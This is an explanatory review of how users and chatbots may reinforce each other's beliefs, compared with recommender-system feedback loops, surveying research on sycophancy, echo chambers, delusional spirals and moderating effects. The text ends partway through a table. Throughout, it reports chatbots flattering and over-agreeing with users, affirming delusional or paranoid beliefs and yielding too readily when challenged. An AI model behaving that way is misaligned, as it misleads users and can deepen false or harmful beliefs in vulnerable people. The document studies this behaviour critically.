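# How Users and Chatbots Can Reinforce Each Other's Biases, Compared with Social Media Recommender Systems

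## How a person and a machine can reinforce each other's leanings

In a feedback loop between a person and a computer system, the system's output changes the person, and the changed person's input then changes the system's next output. Social media recommender systems and chatbots can both form such a loop. Recommender systems select and rank posts and videos based on what each user has clicked and watched. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and they compose each reply in response to what the user has just typed. With either one, a person who leans a certain way may get back material that leans the same way, and may then lean further.

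Researchers disagree about how often that last step happens. Some think chatbots amplify what users already believe, so an initial leaning grows as the loop repeats. Others think chatbots pull people towards the middle, or merely follow the user's lead. They disagree partly because studies use the word "bias" for quite different things, and partly because the studies cover different lengths of time.

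### The loop in a social media feed

For every post it might show, a recommender system estimates how likely the user is to click on it, like it, reply to it or keep watching, and it places the posts with the highest estimates near the top. It bases these estimates mostly on how similar users responded to similar posts. These responses are called engagement, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* defines as any score based only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. Engagement appeals to platforms because they can measure it within seconds. A company may want its users to be glad of the service a year from now, but it can't measure that from a single post.

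X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow the steps there. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the 2025 version fills the main timeline. It gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. For each post a model predicts 15 probabilities, one for each kind of response, and a weighted sum of them gives the post its basic score. In the notes to its newer code, X (2026) writes the sum as

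score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

with positive weights for actions such as liking and sharing, and negative ones for blocking, muting and reporting. The weights decide which behaviour the feed rewards. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 release left out the values X actually used. X has since published some: according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the weights it released in August 2026 cut the value of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5.0.

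Whatever the user does next is added to the engagement history, which the recommender uses to make its next predictions. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) uses a simplified model of this loop. The recommender stores the last ten videos a user watched, and if five of them are of type B, the next recommendation is of type B with probability one half. Each B video the user watches makes another one more likely. If she watches every video recommended to her, chance alone will eventually fill all ten places with a single type, and the recommender will then recommend only that type.

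That is a rabbit hole, a run of recommendations that narrows towards one kind of content. The rule does not require B to be extreme, so B could be cookery. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, therefore measured narrowing separately from what they call radicalization pathways, where recommendations become both narrower and more extreme. They had some participants click on whatever interested them and others follow a fixed rule, because a watch history alone cannot show whether the user or the algorithm caused the change.

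Real users are harder to steer than the one in the toy version. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. They can also leave. Formal models of the loop now cover different kinds of users. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) models a user who prefers news that confirms their opinions. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models wary users who limit the shift in their opinions by consuming less.

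### The loop in a conversation

A chatbot's feedback loop runs through the text of the conversation, since it has no stock of posts to choose from. The user sends a message, the software passes the model that message and the earlier conversation, and the model generates a reply. The user reads the reply, which may or may not persuade them, and writes another message. *Context windows*, a technical guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses "context window" to mean all the text a model can draw on when it generates a response, and notes that each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. By the tenth exchange, the input includes ten messages from the user and nine earlier replies from the chatbot.

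Current flagship Claude models can take up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of context, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. When a conversation nears the limit, the app replaces the history with a summary, which may omit some details.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a belief might grow in conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot validates what the user believes, which strengthens the belief. The user then expresses the stronger belief, which becomes part of the chatbot's context and biases its next reply. The researchers tested this in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, with one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing users with varying degrees of paranoia and another playing the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on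 the other. Because no people took part, this is evidence only about how that model responds to paranoid text.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, divide the influence in a conversation into four paths. The user's statements affect the chatbot's, and the chatbot's affect the user's. The user's earlier statements also affect the user's later ones, and the chatbot's earlier replies, which stay in its context, affect its later ones. This division matters for reading any study of the subject, because a person whose messages grow more extreme over an evening may have been talking themselves into it, and would perhaps have done the same writing alone in a notebook. Mehta and colleagues fitted their model to the chat logs of nineteen people who had shown delusional thinking, which is far from an ordinary sample, but the same four paths exist in ordinary conversations,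 such as one about tax policy.

### Agreement and sycophancy

The chatbot contributes to the loop only if its replies lean toward the user's views. When they lean too far, this is usually called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. A chatbot that agrees with a user that the Earth is round is therefore not being sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, define the term in nearly the same way, using "excessively" in place of "more than the facts warrant".

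*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a reply as sycophantic agreement only if it repeats a user's false claim and the same model answers the question correctly when the prompt is neutral. The second condition excludes errors the model would make even without the user's claim. The paper classifies praise for the user separately.

This test needs a right answer, and there is none for whether abortion should be legal, or for many of the disputes people bring to chatbots, so researchers have improvised. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field and identified five core ways of measuring sycophancy, but found that the research did not evaluate how people perceive it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) has since partly addressed that omission. In three studies with a total of 877 participants,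 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. Their ratings sorted into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. The three were only weakly to moderately correlated, so a chatbot may gush while contradicting the user, or agree with everything in a dry tone. However, the participants judged other people's conversations, and users may be slower to notice flattery in their own.

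In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, an early attempt to count agreement, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave 333 short opinions on climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism to five models that are now long out of date. The title borrows a term from the debate on social media, where an echo chamber is a setting in which a person meets mostly views like their own. On average, the models agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.6 to 6.2. The experiment did not separate warranted agreement from sycophancy, and it had no users whose views could change. It covers one of the four paths, from the user's words to the chatbot's.

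### What "bias" covers

Suppose a survey asks people how much they support gun control, from 0 to 100, and someone answers 70. Her position is 70, and her attitude extremity is 20, the distance from the midpoint of 50. If she later answers 30, her position has moved by 40 points, but her extremity is still 20. Certainty is how sure she is of her answer, and it can rise while the answer stays at 70.

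Accuracy is whether a belief is true. A belief can become more extreme without becoming less accurate. For example, the accurate answer to whether vaccines cause autism is at the far end of the scale. Affective polarization is dislike of the other side, and a person can come to despise her opponents without changing her mind about any policy. It differs from polarization in the plain sense, which is the distance between groups' positions. That distance stays the same if both groups move ten points in the same direction.

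A result on any one of these is weak evidence about the rest, and studies that share a headline often measure different ones. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, summarizes three studies. One, called SycEval, tested whether chatbots changed their answers in mathematics and medicine when a user objected, so it concerns the chatbots' accuracy. Cheng and colleagues measured how strongly people felt they were in the right about a personal dispute after reading responses from a sycophantic chatbot or talking with one, compared with a non-sycophantic chatbot. Rathje and colleagues measured political attitudes and found that after a brief conversation with a chatbot instructed to validate the user, extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. Iyer reports no measure of affective polarization from any of the three, so these results don't show whether a flattering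 chatbot makes people think worse of their opponents.

### One conversation, weeks of use, retraining

Within a conversation, earlier messages stay in the context and keep influencing later ones. Most experiments cover only a single conversation, because researchers can get volunteers for an hour but not for a month.

Over weeks, the important factor is memory, the information about a user that a chatbot carries from one conversation to the next. In Anthropic's products, the model writes a note during one conversation, and the software inserts it into the context at the start of a later one. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has drawn on the user's past chats since April 2025, and a 2026 version builds a fuller picture from many conversations at once. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and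 connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, and explains how users can correct what is remembered, switch memory off or open a temporary chat that creates no memories. A political opinion that a user voiced in March can thus shape a reply in June even if she hasn't repeated it, though this doesn't necessarily make the reply more agreeable.

Retraining, which changes the model itself, is slower still. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people score sample replies and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like those that scored well. Dohnány and colleagues argue that raters enjoy validation like everybody else, so the model learns to supply it. Ordinary conversations can also be used for training. OpenAI, for example, may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user has turned that setting off. This feedback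 loop works across a population, since the people whose ratings taught the model to agree are mostly not the people it later agrees with.

Recommender systems go through the same cycle, which *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) divides into collecting data from users, training a model on the data, and showing users the model's results. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes a problem this cycle caused at the image-sharing site. Once Pinterest's first ranking model was live, the logs contained only responses to images that the model had already ranked highly. When engineers trained a new model with the same features on those logs, it could not outperform the old one. They then showed unranked images on a small random share of requests to collect data that the old model had not shaped. The cycle had narrowed the training data, but nobody measured whether Pinterest's users had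 changed.

### A small calculation

Some arithmetic helps show what growth would require. The numbers were chosen for convenience and are not estimates of how any chatbot or person behaves.

Let x be the user's leaning, measured as distance from the midpoint of a scale. The chatbot's reply expresses a position k times as far out, at kx, and the user moves a fraction a of the way towards it. The new leaning is

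x + a(kx − x) = x[1 + a(k − 1)]

so every exchange multiplies the leaning by 1 + a(k − 1). With a = 0.1, meaning that the user closes a tenth of the gap each time, the leaning changes as follows.

| Reply's position relative to the user's (k) | Multiplier per exchange | After 10 exchanges | After 30 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (a fifth further out) | 1.02 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| 1.0 (the same) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
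| 0.8 (a fifth closer to the middle) | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The woman who answered 70 on gun control would end up at about 86 in the top row and about 61 in the bottom one. In the middle row, where the replies simply agree with her, she stays at 70 however long she talks. A user's position grows more extreme only if the replies go further than she did, perhaps by adding an argument she had not thought of or by putting her own point more strongly. Otherwise, only her certainty can grow, which may happen if she takes each agreement as fresh confirmation. Counts of agreement like the one by Nehring and colleagues cannot show whether replies preserve a position or push it further, because a reply with k = 1 and a reply with k = 1.2 both count as "agree".

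The constant multiplier is the least realistic part of the calculation. If the top row continued, the user would pass the end of the scale at the 47th exchange, which is absurd. People also tire of hearing the same thing. If each exchange has nine tenths of the pull of the previous one, a leaning under k = 1.2 never grows beyond about 1.22 times its starting size, however long the conversation. The calculation also assumes that the full effect of one reply on the user lasts until the next. Mehta and colleagues similarly argue that the influence of delusional messages accumulates if it lasts until the next such message, and that the system tends to damp itself if the influence fades sooner.

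A chatbot's replies might also express one fixed position, whatever the user writes. With the same a, the user would then close about 96% of the distance to that position in 30 exchanges. Someone who started further out than that position would become more moderate, and someone who started between it and the middle would become more extreme. This is ordinary persuasion rather than a feedback loop, because the replies do not depend on the user. Researchers who recorded only people's positions before and after the conversation could easily mistake it for a loop.

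## The view that chatbots amplify what users already believe

People who hold this view think that ordinary use of a chatbot can turn a slight leaning into a strong one. A chatbot can do this without an agenda of its own if it agrees readily, is available at any hour and seems neutral. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) makes the broadest version of the claim. It argues that language models exaggerate the biases of the people whose writing they learned from, and that users then pick up the exaggerated biases.

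A chatbot may amplify a user's beliefs by agreeing with them. A friend who hears that someone's colleagues are plotting against him will probably ask what else could explain their behaviour. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) calls this friction and warns that a chatbot which adapts to the user's tone and story may supply none. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that replies to users with inflated ideas of themselves averaged 3.27 for sycophancy, compared with 1.72 for replies to unethical proposals. The paper describes a cycle in which such a user gets affirmation, comes back with a similar question and gets it again. The audit scored only the models' replies, so it did not test whether users come back. Simple guardrails cut the sycophancy score by 60.9%, so developers could presumably weaken the cycle if it exists.

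Because chatbots are so readily available, they may replace contact with people who would disagree with the user. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious users may come to prefer a companion that cannot reject them and has no needs to accommodate, and so have fewer chances to check their ideas against other people's. A user who dislikes how the chatbot responds can give it new instructions or start a new conversation.

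Dohnány and colleagues point out that chatbots often sound fluent and confident whether or not they are right, and that users tend to underestimate how sycophantic they are. A chatbot's agreement can therefore feel like outside confirmation. *The Chat-Chamber Effect* uses its title phrase to describe loops in which users trust and absorb unverified, possibly biased information from systems like ChatGPT.

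The wording of a question can also bias the answer, even when the chatbot doesn't flatter the user. Someone who asks why coffee is unhealthy will get reasons why it is. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied this on Google, ChatGPT, AI-powered Bing and systems they built. They found that people's biased searches and the tools' narrow focus on relevance can combine to reinforce existing beliefs. Changing the algorithm helped more than trying to change how people searched.

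*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* also supports this view, with a mathematical model in which agreement misleads even ideal reasoners. So do experiments summarized by Stanford (2026), in which agreeable advice left people more convinced they were right. In the real conversations analyzed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user.

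### Glickman and Sharot's experiments

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the best-known laboratory evidence for amplification, from a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first task, 50 people each saw 100 sets of twelve faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, so an unbiased person would answer "more sad" 50% of the time, but the participants did so 53.08% of the time. The bias was larger in the first block of trials (56.72%) than afterward (51.87%).

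The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, of which it classified 65.33% as more sad. The same kind of network trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the bias came from the human answers.

Glickman and Sharot attribute the growth of the bias from 3 points to 15 to noise in the participants' answers, which were right only 63% of the time. When a network cannot predict a noisy answer from the faces, it can still match slightly more answers by favouring the more common one. For example, if the faces gave no clue and 53% of the answers were "sad", guessing "sad" every time would match 53% of them, while guessing "sad" 53% of the time would match only about 50.2%. The researchers checked this explanation with artificial data. A network trained on random answers with a 3-point lean towards "sad"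 classified every set of faces as sad, while one trained on correct answers, with just enough of them switched to produce the same lean, kept a bias of 3 points.

Next, fifty new people did 150 trials alone and called 49.9% of the sets more sad. They then did 300 trials with the network, answering each one, seeing the network's answer and having the chance to change their own. The main measure was their first answer, because copying the network would be weak evidence that they had learned anything. These first answers were "more sad" 50.72% of the time in the first of six blocks with the network and 61.44% in the last, with an average of 56.3%.

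The researchers also ran the chain with people in place of the network. The middle group saw the first group's answers to 100 sets and then judged ten new sets alone. They called 54.8% of these more sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's figure. Another 50 participants saw the middle group's answers, and their rate of "more sad" judgments barely changed, from 50.6% when judging alone to 51.45%.

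The network's answers were more biased than the human partners' answers, and participants knew the network was an AI. To separate the effects of these two differences, Glickman and Sharot misled two more groups of fifty about whose answers they were seeing.

| Whose answers participants saw | Whose they thought they were | Rise in "more sad" answers over baseline | How often they switched after a disagreement |
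|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | An AI's | 6.4 points | 32.7% |
| The network's | A person's | 3.9 points | 16.8% |
| People's | An AI's | 2.5 points | 31.8% |
| People's | A person's | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11.3% |

Both differences mattered. People deferred to human answers nearly three times as often when they thought an AI had produced them. This is good evidence for the amplification view's claim about trust, at least on a task where people may reasonably expect a machine to do better. *AI-induced hyper-learning in humans* (2024), by the same two researchers, argues more generally that people can learn faster from AI than from each other, because its signal is less noisy, it can process more data and produce persuasive arguments, and in some fields people believe it knows more.

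In another experiment, people's judgments became more biased when they worked with a biased AI and more accurate when they worked with an accurate one. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, with help from three simple programs, one always correct, one about 25 points too high on average and one erratic. With the biased program, people's own estimates were 2.66 points too high on average, up from 0.62 when they worked alone. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.03 points to 13.48. In longer follow-ups with fifty people for each program, the bias was 5.03 points and the accuracy gain was 3.55, and both grew with exposure. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was about the same.

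The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time, whereas men of any race hold 44.3% of such jobs in the United States. In each of 100 trials, fifty participants saw three of these pictures for 1.5 seconds. Before and after, they chose which of six people of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32.36% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.20% after. Among fifty others who saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.42% to 27.28%. The experiment covered only one high-status job and tested participants immediately after they saw the pictures. Glickman and Sharot say that nobody yet knows how long such effects last.

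### A chain of people or a loop with one user

The face experiment shows a bias being amplified along a chain, from one group of people to a network and on to other people. For a chatbot to amplify a user's own beliefs in conversation, the user's words would have to change its next reply. The new participants in this experiment couldn't affect the network, which the researchers had trained once on other people's answers. It leaned toward "sad" for everyone, including anyone inclined to see happy faces.

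The participants also had hardly any leaning left to amplify. They answered "more sad" 52.23% of the time at the start of their solo trials but averaged 49.23% in the later blocks, before they had seen any of the network's answers. By the end they had moved about three quarters of the way from their baseline to the network's 65.33%. This roughly fits persuasion towards a fixed position, and the shift would probably level off at the network's rate.

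Participants switched answers on 32.72% of the trials where the network disagreed with them, and on only 0.3% of those where it agreed. In a supplementary experiment, people working without a partner switched 3.97% of the time, so agreement made people more likely to stick to their answers. A sycophantic chatbot mostly agrees with its users, and on this evidence its most immediate effect might be to stop them from having second thoughts.

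Glickman and Sharot still have grounds for generalizing. They found the effect across different tasks, ways of responding and kinds of AI, including one system that millions of people use. The causes they identify apply beyond faces, since large language models also learn from human material full of biases and people also tend to rate AI highly. They claim only that an existing bias can grow, not that every AI system is biased or that every interaction spreads bias. That seems fair for stereotypes and errors that a model has picked up from its training data. Extending the claim to a user's own view of immigration takes more inference, because the model first receives that view in the user's message.

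Other writers do not always note that the experiments did not use chatbots. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a mental health review, lists them among its key references as evidence for feedback loops, beside a study of sycophantic chatbots. Dohnány and colleagues are more careful and cite the experiments as work on "non-chatbot" AI.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that models and their users amplify bias in a loop. They cite hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. In their account, such decisions shape the text and feedback that train the next model, so each generation ends up more biased than the last. They also cite evidence that many biases have grown in newer models, but that growth could have other causes, including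 changes in training methods. Showing that the loop is responsible would require tracing the bias through people's decisions and back into the training data.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs of AI bias reaching human forecasters by comparing their errors across categories of question with those of language models. If forecasters had been absorbing the models' biases, the two patterns should have become more alike after ChatGPT came out. Instead, the correlation between them fell from 0.87 to −0.28. This doesn't rule out an influence, because the mix of questions may also have changed. The paper interprets the results to mean that the models inherited human errors, and that the danger lies in a chatbot confirming an error the person might otherwise have corrected, which it calls a "bias lock". The forecasting data do not test that idea directly, but it fits the 0.3% figure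 from the face task rather well.

### Technological *folie à deux*

Dohnány and colleagues describe something closer to a real-time feedback loop between user and chatbot. They adapt the psychiatric term *folie à deux*, which refers to two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other, to cases where one of the two is a chatbot. They add that they are not attributing real beliefs to the chatbot.

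On this view, traits of both users and chatbots contribute to the amplification. Confirmation bias leads users to give too much weight to whatever fits their existing beliefs, and motivated reasoning leads them towards comforting conclusions. Homophily, the preference for like-minded company, attracts them to agreeable chatbots. Users also readily attribute understanding and intentions to things that talk. Chatbots are sycophantic, back down readily when challenged, have a human-like design and can take on whatever role the conversation suggests.

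Together these tendencies sustain the cycle of validation and growing conviction. A user who suspects his colleagues may treat the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion because it seems to understand him. If he expresses a doubt, the chatbot may drop its earlier position too easily to be much help as a check. Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk among people with mental health difficulties. People with psychosis, for example, are liable to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and isolated people may talk to chatbots more. Dohnány and colleagues think the same mechanisms probably affect the wider population in subtler ways.

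In simulated conversations described in Dohnány and colleagues' accepted manuscript, more paranoid messages from either the user or the chatbot predicted more paranoid replies from the other. Each of the 300 conversations opened with the simulated user wondering whether coworkers had left him out of a lunch on purpose. The researchers gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions, and ran each pairing of user and chatbot ten times. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. After allowing for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and each side's own earlier messages, the coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user.

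Neither coefficient alone shows that paranoia grows. If a rise in the user's paranoia affected his later messages only through the chatbot's next reply, about 17% of the rise would return (0.450 × 0.374), and it would soon die out. For paranoia to build, each side's earlier messages must also continue to strongly influence later ones. The researchers measured growth separately, by subtracting the first paranoia rating in a conversation from the last.

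A bigger problem is that the coefficient from chatbot to user describes only how GPT-4o-mini writes when it plays a paranoid person. Real people may lose interest, take breaks or talk to someone else. Since the same model wrote both sides, both coefficients may partly reflect a single habit of matching the tone of the text so far. The researchers also assigned the chatbot's personas, at least one of which was meant to reinforce paranoia, so they did not test the model as released. They defend this choice by arguing that similar behaviour might plausibly emerge over a long conversation, which is possible, but the simulation assumes that it does.

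Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call many parts of their proposal speculative and say that nobody knows how common such loops are. They take the idea seriously partly because of evidence from outside the simulation. Two of them practise in British mental health clinics and have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania, and news reports describe comparable cases. These cases justify concern, but they can't establish what the chatbot caused, since a person becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot a great deal because of the illness.

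### The first echo-chamber studies

The claim that chatbots are echo chambers predates most of this evidence. Nehring and colleagues gave five early models single statements adapted from tweets and counted how often each model agreed with the opinions. One small model, Godel, agreed with the statement that feminists are unstable, while ChatGPT objected to a generalization about religious people. The researchers warned that models echoing their users could lead to polarization and radicalization. This was a reasonable guess, but the study did not include any users.

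In the first experiment in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), 115 Americans researched health care, student debt or sanctuary cities, and then wrote a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents. On average, the percentage of a person's queries that favoured their existing view exceeded the percentage that opposed it by 1.46 points with the search engine, and by 15.00 and 16.15 points with the two versions of the chatbot.

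However, attitudes did not shift significantly in any group. The average movement towards a person's own side was between −0.08 and 0.08 on a six-point scale, and the essays were equally one-sided whichever system people had used. Chatbot users did afterwards show a stronger preference for an article on their own side. They rated their agreement with it about 1.8 points higher than with an opposing article on a five-point scale, compared with 0.80 points higher for search engine users.

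Comparing queries may exaggerate the difference between the systems. Search engine users could also be selective when choosing which results to open, and they opened an average of 4.48 articles on their own side and 3.28 on the other. Chatbot users had no list of results to choose from, so they may have expressed more of their selectivity in their queries.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues recruited 148 more people, gave the chatbot either the user's own opinion or the opposite one, and compared the results with those from the neutral chatbot. When the chatbot shared their opinion, people's queries leaned towards their own view by 42.92 points, compared with 15.57 for the neutral chatbot. Their attitudes also moved 0.27 points further in the direction they already leaned, while attitudes in the neutral group did not move, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance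 (p = 0.053). When the chatbot held the opposite opinion, people's queries still leaned towards their own view by 12.33 points, only slightly less than with the neutral chatbot.

The jump in one-sided queries is the closest these early studies come to showing a feedback loop with real people. The system's replies changed what users asked next, in sessions that averaged fewer than four queries. But because the experimenters had fixed the chatbot's opinion in advance, a more one-sided question could lead to a more one-sided answer without making that opinion any stronger.

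## The view that chatbots moderate users, or only follow them

Two groups of writers doubt that chatbots amplify what users believe. One group thinks chatbots draw people towards expert or centrist opinion, because millions of users consult the same few models. The other thinks users already hold their beliefs when they come to the chatbot, which supplies only the details.

### Why chatbots might favour expert opinion

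The philosopher Dan Williams argued for the moderating view in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He argues that social media shifted power from experts and gatekeepers to the wider public, and that language models shift it back, which makes them "a technocratising force". Roper (2026) quotes that phrase with approval in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* According to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade*, Williams builds on Dylan Matthews, who thinks social media drove people's views of reality apart and chatbots bring them closer together.

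The argument that chatbots moderate users starts from where the content comes from. Anyone can post on social media, and each user sees a different selection of posts. The most popular chatbots are made by a handful of companies, which train them on much the same text and sell them as sources of correct answers. A company whose chatbot told accountants whatever they hoped to hear would presumably lose them as customers. Two people who disagree should therefore get roughly the same answer to the same question, close to what a well-read specialist would tell them. If so, the user's opinion does little to change the reply, and there is hardly any feedback loop.

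Chatbots seem fairly alike in their politics, though perhaps not for much longer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven of them political quizzes and found that only Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. It also found that newer chatbots on conservative social media sites were starting to make the field more politically divided. If people come to choose a chatbot for its politics, as many choose a newspaper, they will no longer get their information from a common source.

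### The *Financial Times* analysis

The best-known evidence for the moderating view is an article by John Burn-Murdoch in the *Financial Times* of 28 March 2026, "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he argues that the printing press and TikTok amplified radical voices by letting more people publish, while radio and television were expensive to enter and favoured elites and experts. He thinks chatbots probably belong with radio and television. He took the public's own views from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans.

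James Rosen-Birch, a critic of the article, described its method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch used language models as simulated users and told half of them what to believe, based on the survey data. He then had them discuss political subjects with several mainstream chatbots. To estimate each simulated user's position after the conversation, he took a weighted average of the view it had first stated (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%).

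He classed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as centre-left and Grok as centre-right, and concluded that chatbots nudge people away from the extremes towards moderate positions in line with expert opinion. He contrasted this with social media, where he says the radical left and right are over-represented, citing an earlier column of his own.

The averaging step has a large effect on the result. Suppose one user is at 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, another is at 90, and the chatbot gives both a reply at 45. The formula moves them to 17 and 81, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 64. Giving both users the same reply closes a fifth of the gap wherever that reply is on the scale, even at 100. The gap grows only if the replies are further apart than the users are. Replies at 5 and 95, for example, would move the users to 9 and 91. Burn-Murdoch could therefore find out where the replies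 were on the scale, and on his account they were more moderate than the users with extreme opinions, but he had to assume how far a person moves after reading them.

Rosen-Birch objects to that assumption in particular. Burn-Murdoch supported it with a *Science* study of models instructed to persuade people, and Rosen-Birch says the study's results do not justify assuming a 20% shift for everyone who talks to an ordinary chatbot. He also doubts that one language model's response to another reveals much about people. His complaint that the article overlooks sycophancy seems less damaging, at least for short exchanges. If the chatbots had been strongly sycophantic, their replies to the opinionated simulated users would have been close to those users' own positions, and the averages would have shown little moderation.

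### When people had the conversations

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) comes closer to testing the moderating view. It compares chatbots with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens gives its opinions before and after reading balanced briefing material, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts. In the chatbot experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, with an average of 6.6 messages from the participant.

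Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. The control group showed no such pattern. The six models influenced opinion in much the same way, which supports the idea that different chatbots move their users' opinions in a similar direction. The shifts were small compared with those in earlier research on models told to persuade.

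However, the chatbot conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. In the deliberative polls, the spread of opinion had narrowed by 0.13 points on an 11-point scale. After the chatbot conversations, it widened by about 0.1 points, although the difference from the control group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). Average opinion seems to have moved towards the informed view while individuals stayed as far apart as before. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation, since a chatbot may contradict people less than a citizen from the other party would, but they did not test it.

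Half of the twelve topics were about rules for chatbots, on which the parties may have had little disagreement. Other work has found more moderation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT had depolarizing effects.

A chatbot may also moderate some conversations and not others. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that models have no political loyalties and tend to affirm whoever is using them. This strengthens the shared view when like-minded people use models to write to one another, but may lead the model to concede part of the other side's case when opponents do. On this account, whether a chatbot moderates its users depends more on whom they are writing to than on any pull towards expert opinion.

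### A shared slant is also a bias

Even if chatbots brought everyone closer to one position, it would be the model's position, which may differ from that of experts. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared language models' political preferences with German voters' choices and found that the models leaned left, especially the larger and newer ones. The comparison could not show whether the models had influenced any voters. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) uses the term "manufactured consensus" for the risk that such a slant, together with sycophancy, shapes users' opinions without their noticing.

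Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested whether people follow a slanted chatbot. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. According to Petrova (2025), in *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*, the slant came from hidden instructions attached to each message, such as one to respond as a radical left-wing Democrat. Participants sent about five messages on average and did not know that the chatbot might be biased.

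In one task, participants learned about obscure issues, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. On issues that conservatives usually support, the odds of a larger rightward shift were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative version as for those who used the neutral one. In both parties, people who used the liberal version had less than half the odds of those who used the neutral one. The conservative version did not significantly affect Republicans, perhaps because they already agreed with it.

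On issues that liberals usually support, the conservative version moved both parties to the right, with odds about four times as high. The liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, but only because the neutral one also moved both parties to the left, which Fisher and colleagues did not expect. This result bears most directly on ordinary chatbots, since the neutral version had no instruction to take a side and usually refused to when given a standard political test.

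In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The largest changes came when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's (average change, in percentage points of the budget):

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
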